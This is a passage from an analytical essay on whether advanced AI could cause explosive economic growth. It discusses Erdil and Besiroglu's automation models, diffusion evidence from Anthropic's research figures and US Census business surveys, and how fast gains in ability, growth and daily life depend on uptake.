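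The estimate leaves out robots and assumes software as efficient as the brain, so it shows what is possible more than what is likely. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that all the world's computers at the time could have run at most about 100 million such workers. None of their models requires anyone to transform themselves, although somebody must put the machines to work.

They also considered partial automation, in which the tasks left to people limit output. If machines did 90 per cent of all tasks at almost no cost and the people already doing the rest carried on, output might rise tenfold. If everyone else moved into those remaining tasks too, it would rise a hundredfold. The extra factor of ten therefore depends on people changing jobs, which could take many years of retraining. For growth to average 30 per cent a year, the hundredfold rise would have to happen within about seventeen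 and a half years.

The same formula complicates the slow-transition claim. If machines take over 1 per cent of the original tasks each year, and people always move to the remaining tasks, output rises fourfold over the first fifty years, or by less than 3 per cent a year. Between 90 and 95 per cent automation, it rises fourfold again in only five years, or by about 32 per cent a year. Growth accelerates at the end, as the last bottlenecks disappear, even though adoption continues at the same slow pace throughout.

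Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and judged that none was likely to prevent explosive growth by itself. They thought regulation was unlikely to do so because nearly every government would have to forgo enormous economic gains for decades. They cite England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, which smugglers defeated and the government gave up by the 1840s. The example shows that countries find it hard to keep a valuable technology to themselves, but it is weaker evidence that a technology will spread fast, because the smuggling began in the 1780s and industrial methods still took generations to reach most of the world.

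They also thought slow automation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth. At the slowest plausible pace, they thought, the economy would take 30 to 40 years to go from the first noticeable effects of AI to full automation. If full automation raised output ten-thousandfold over 40 years, using the increase from one of their examples, growth would average about 26 per cent a year, which is below their threshold for explosive growth but far above anything the world economy has sustained. They judged explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI that can do nearly all work arrives, and they warned against confidence in either direction.

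Later work has complicated Erdil and Besiroglu's case without refuting it. Jones and Tonetti found that a future with explosive growth can look just like an ordinary one for about 75 years, which suggests a longer wait than Erdil and Besiroglu expected. Ord's result applies to their model in which growth becomes infinite at a definite date, because that model treats the feedback as continuous. It does not undermine their arguments about cheap digital workers or partial automation, which don't depend on infinite growth.

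### One company's research and a country's firms

Recent figures suggest that AI can spread much faster in a laboratory than in the economy around it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026.

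The two figures measure very different things. A firm can count as a user if it occasionally asks a model to draft a letter, but leading a piece of research is much more demanding. If the Census Bureau asked firms how much of their work AI led, the answer would presumably be far below 22 per cent, so the real gap is probably wider than it looks. However, Anthropic is describing itself, it used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. One would also expect unusually fast uptake at such a company.

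The figure for firms does not suggest especially slow diffusion. If uptake followed a logistic curve through those two points, it would pass half of all firms around the end of 2029 and 90 per cent in 2035. Two survey results are a weak basis for such a curve. Real change might also come only when firms reorganised around the technology, as it did with electric motors.

Anthropic's figure also does not show that the feedback has become self-sustaining, since it describes who leads the work and not how much faster the work goes. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Ord's tenfold speed-up would require 90 per cent of the work to take no time. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their longer forecasts if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also note that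 individual companies may hesitate to publish such figures for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators, which would leave outsiders with much poorer evidence.

### Ability, the economy and people's lives

"Rapid change" could mean rapid gains in what machines can do, rapid economic growth or rapid change in how people live, and these depend on uptake to very different degrees.

Rapid gains in machine ability require hardly any public uptake. A laboratory needs chips, power and funding, and may need some organisations to try its models in practice. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could reach AGI inside a company and remain internal for some time for legal or strategic reasons. Vinge's definition requires only that superhuman intelligence exist, so a singularity could begin before the public had used the system.

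Rapid economic growth requires some firms to use the machines in production, but not most firms. A small sector that kept doubling its output could come to dominate the total, just as a transformed 1 per cent could if its members kept improving. This assumes that the sector can sell what it makes and isn't held up by work that only outsiders do. Measured output may grow slowly where people insist on buying from other people, as chess spectators prefer to watch human players. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively, so economic statistics might leave out much of what mattered.

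Uptake matters most for rapid change in people's lives, though the benefits depend on it more than the harms do. A machine may design an excellent drug in an afternoon, but the drug will cure nobody until a factory makes it, a regulator approves it, a doctor prescribes it and a patient takes it. By contrast, a clerk who has never used AI can lose her job to a competitor's software, and an attacker can use an AI system against a power grid without the customers' consent. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to base safety and security measures on what the systems can do, without waiting for widespread use, while policies on jobs and education can follow the slower evidence from the economy.
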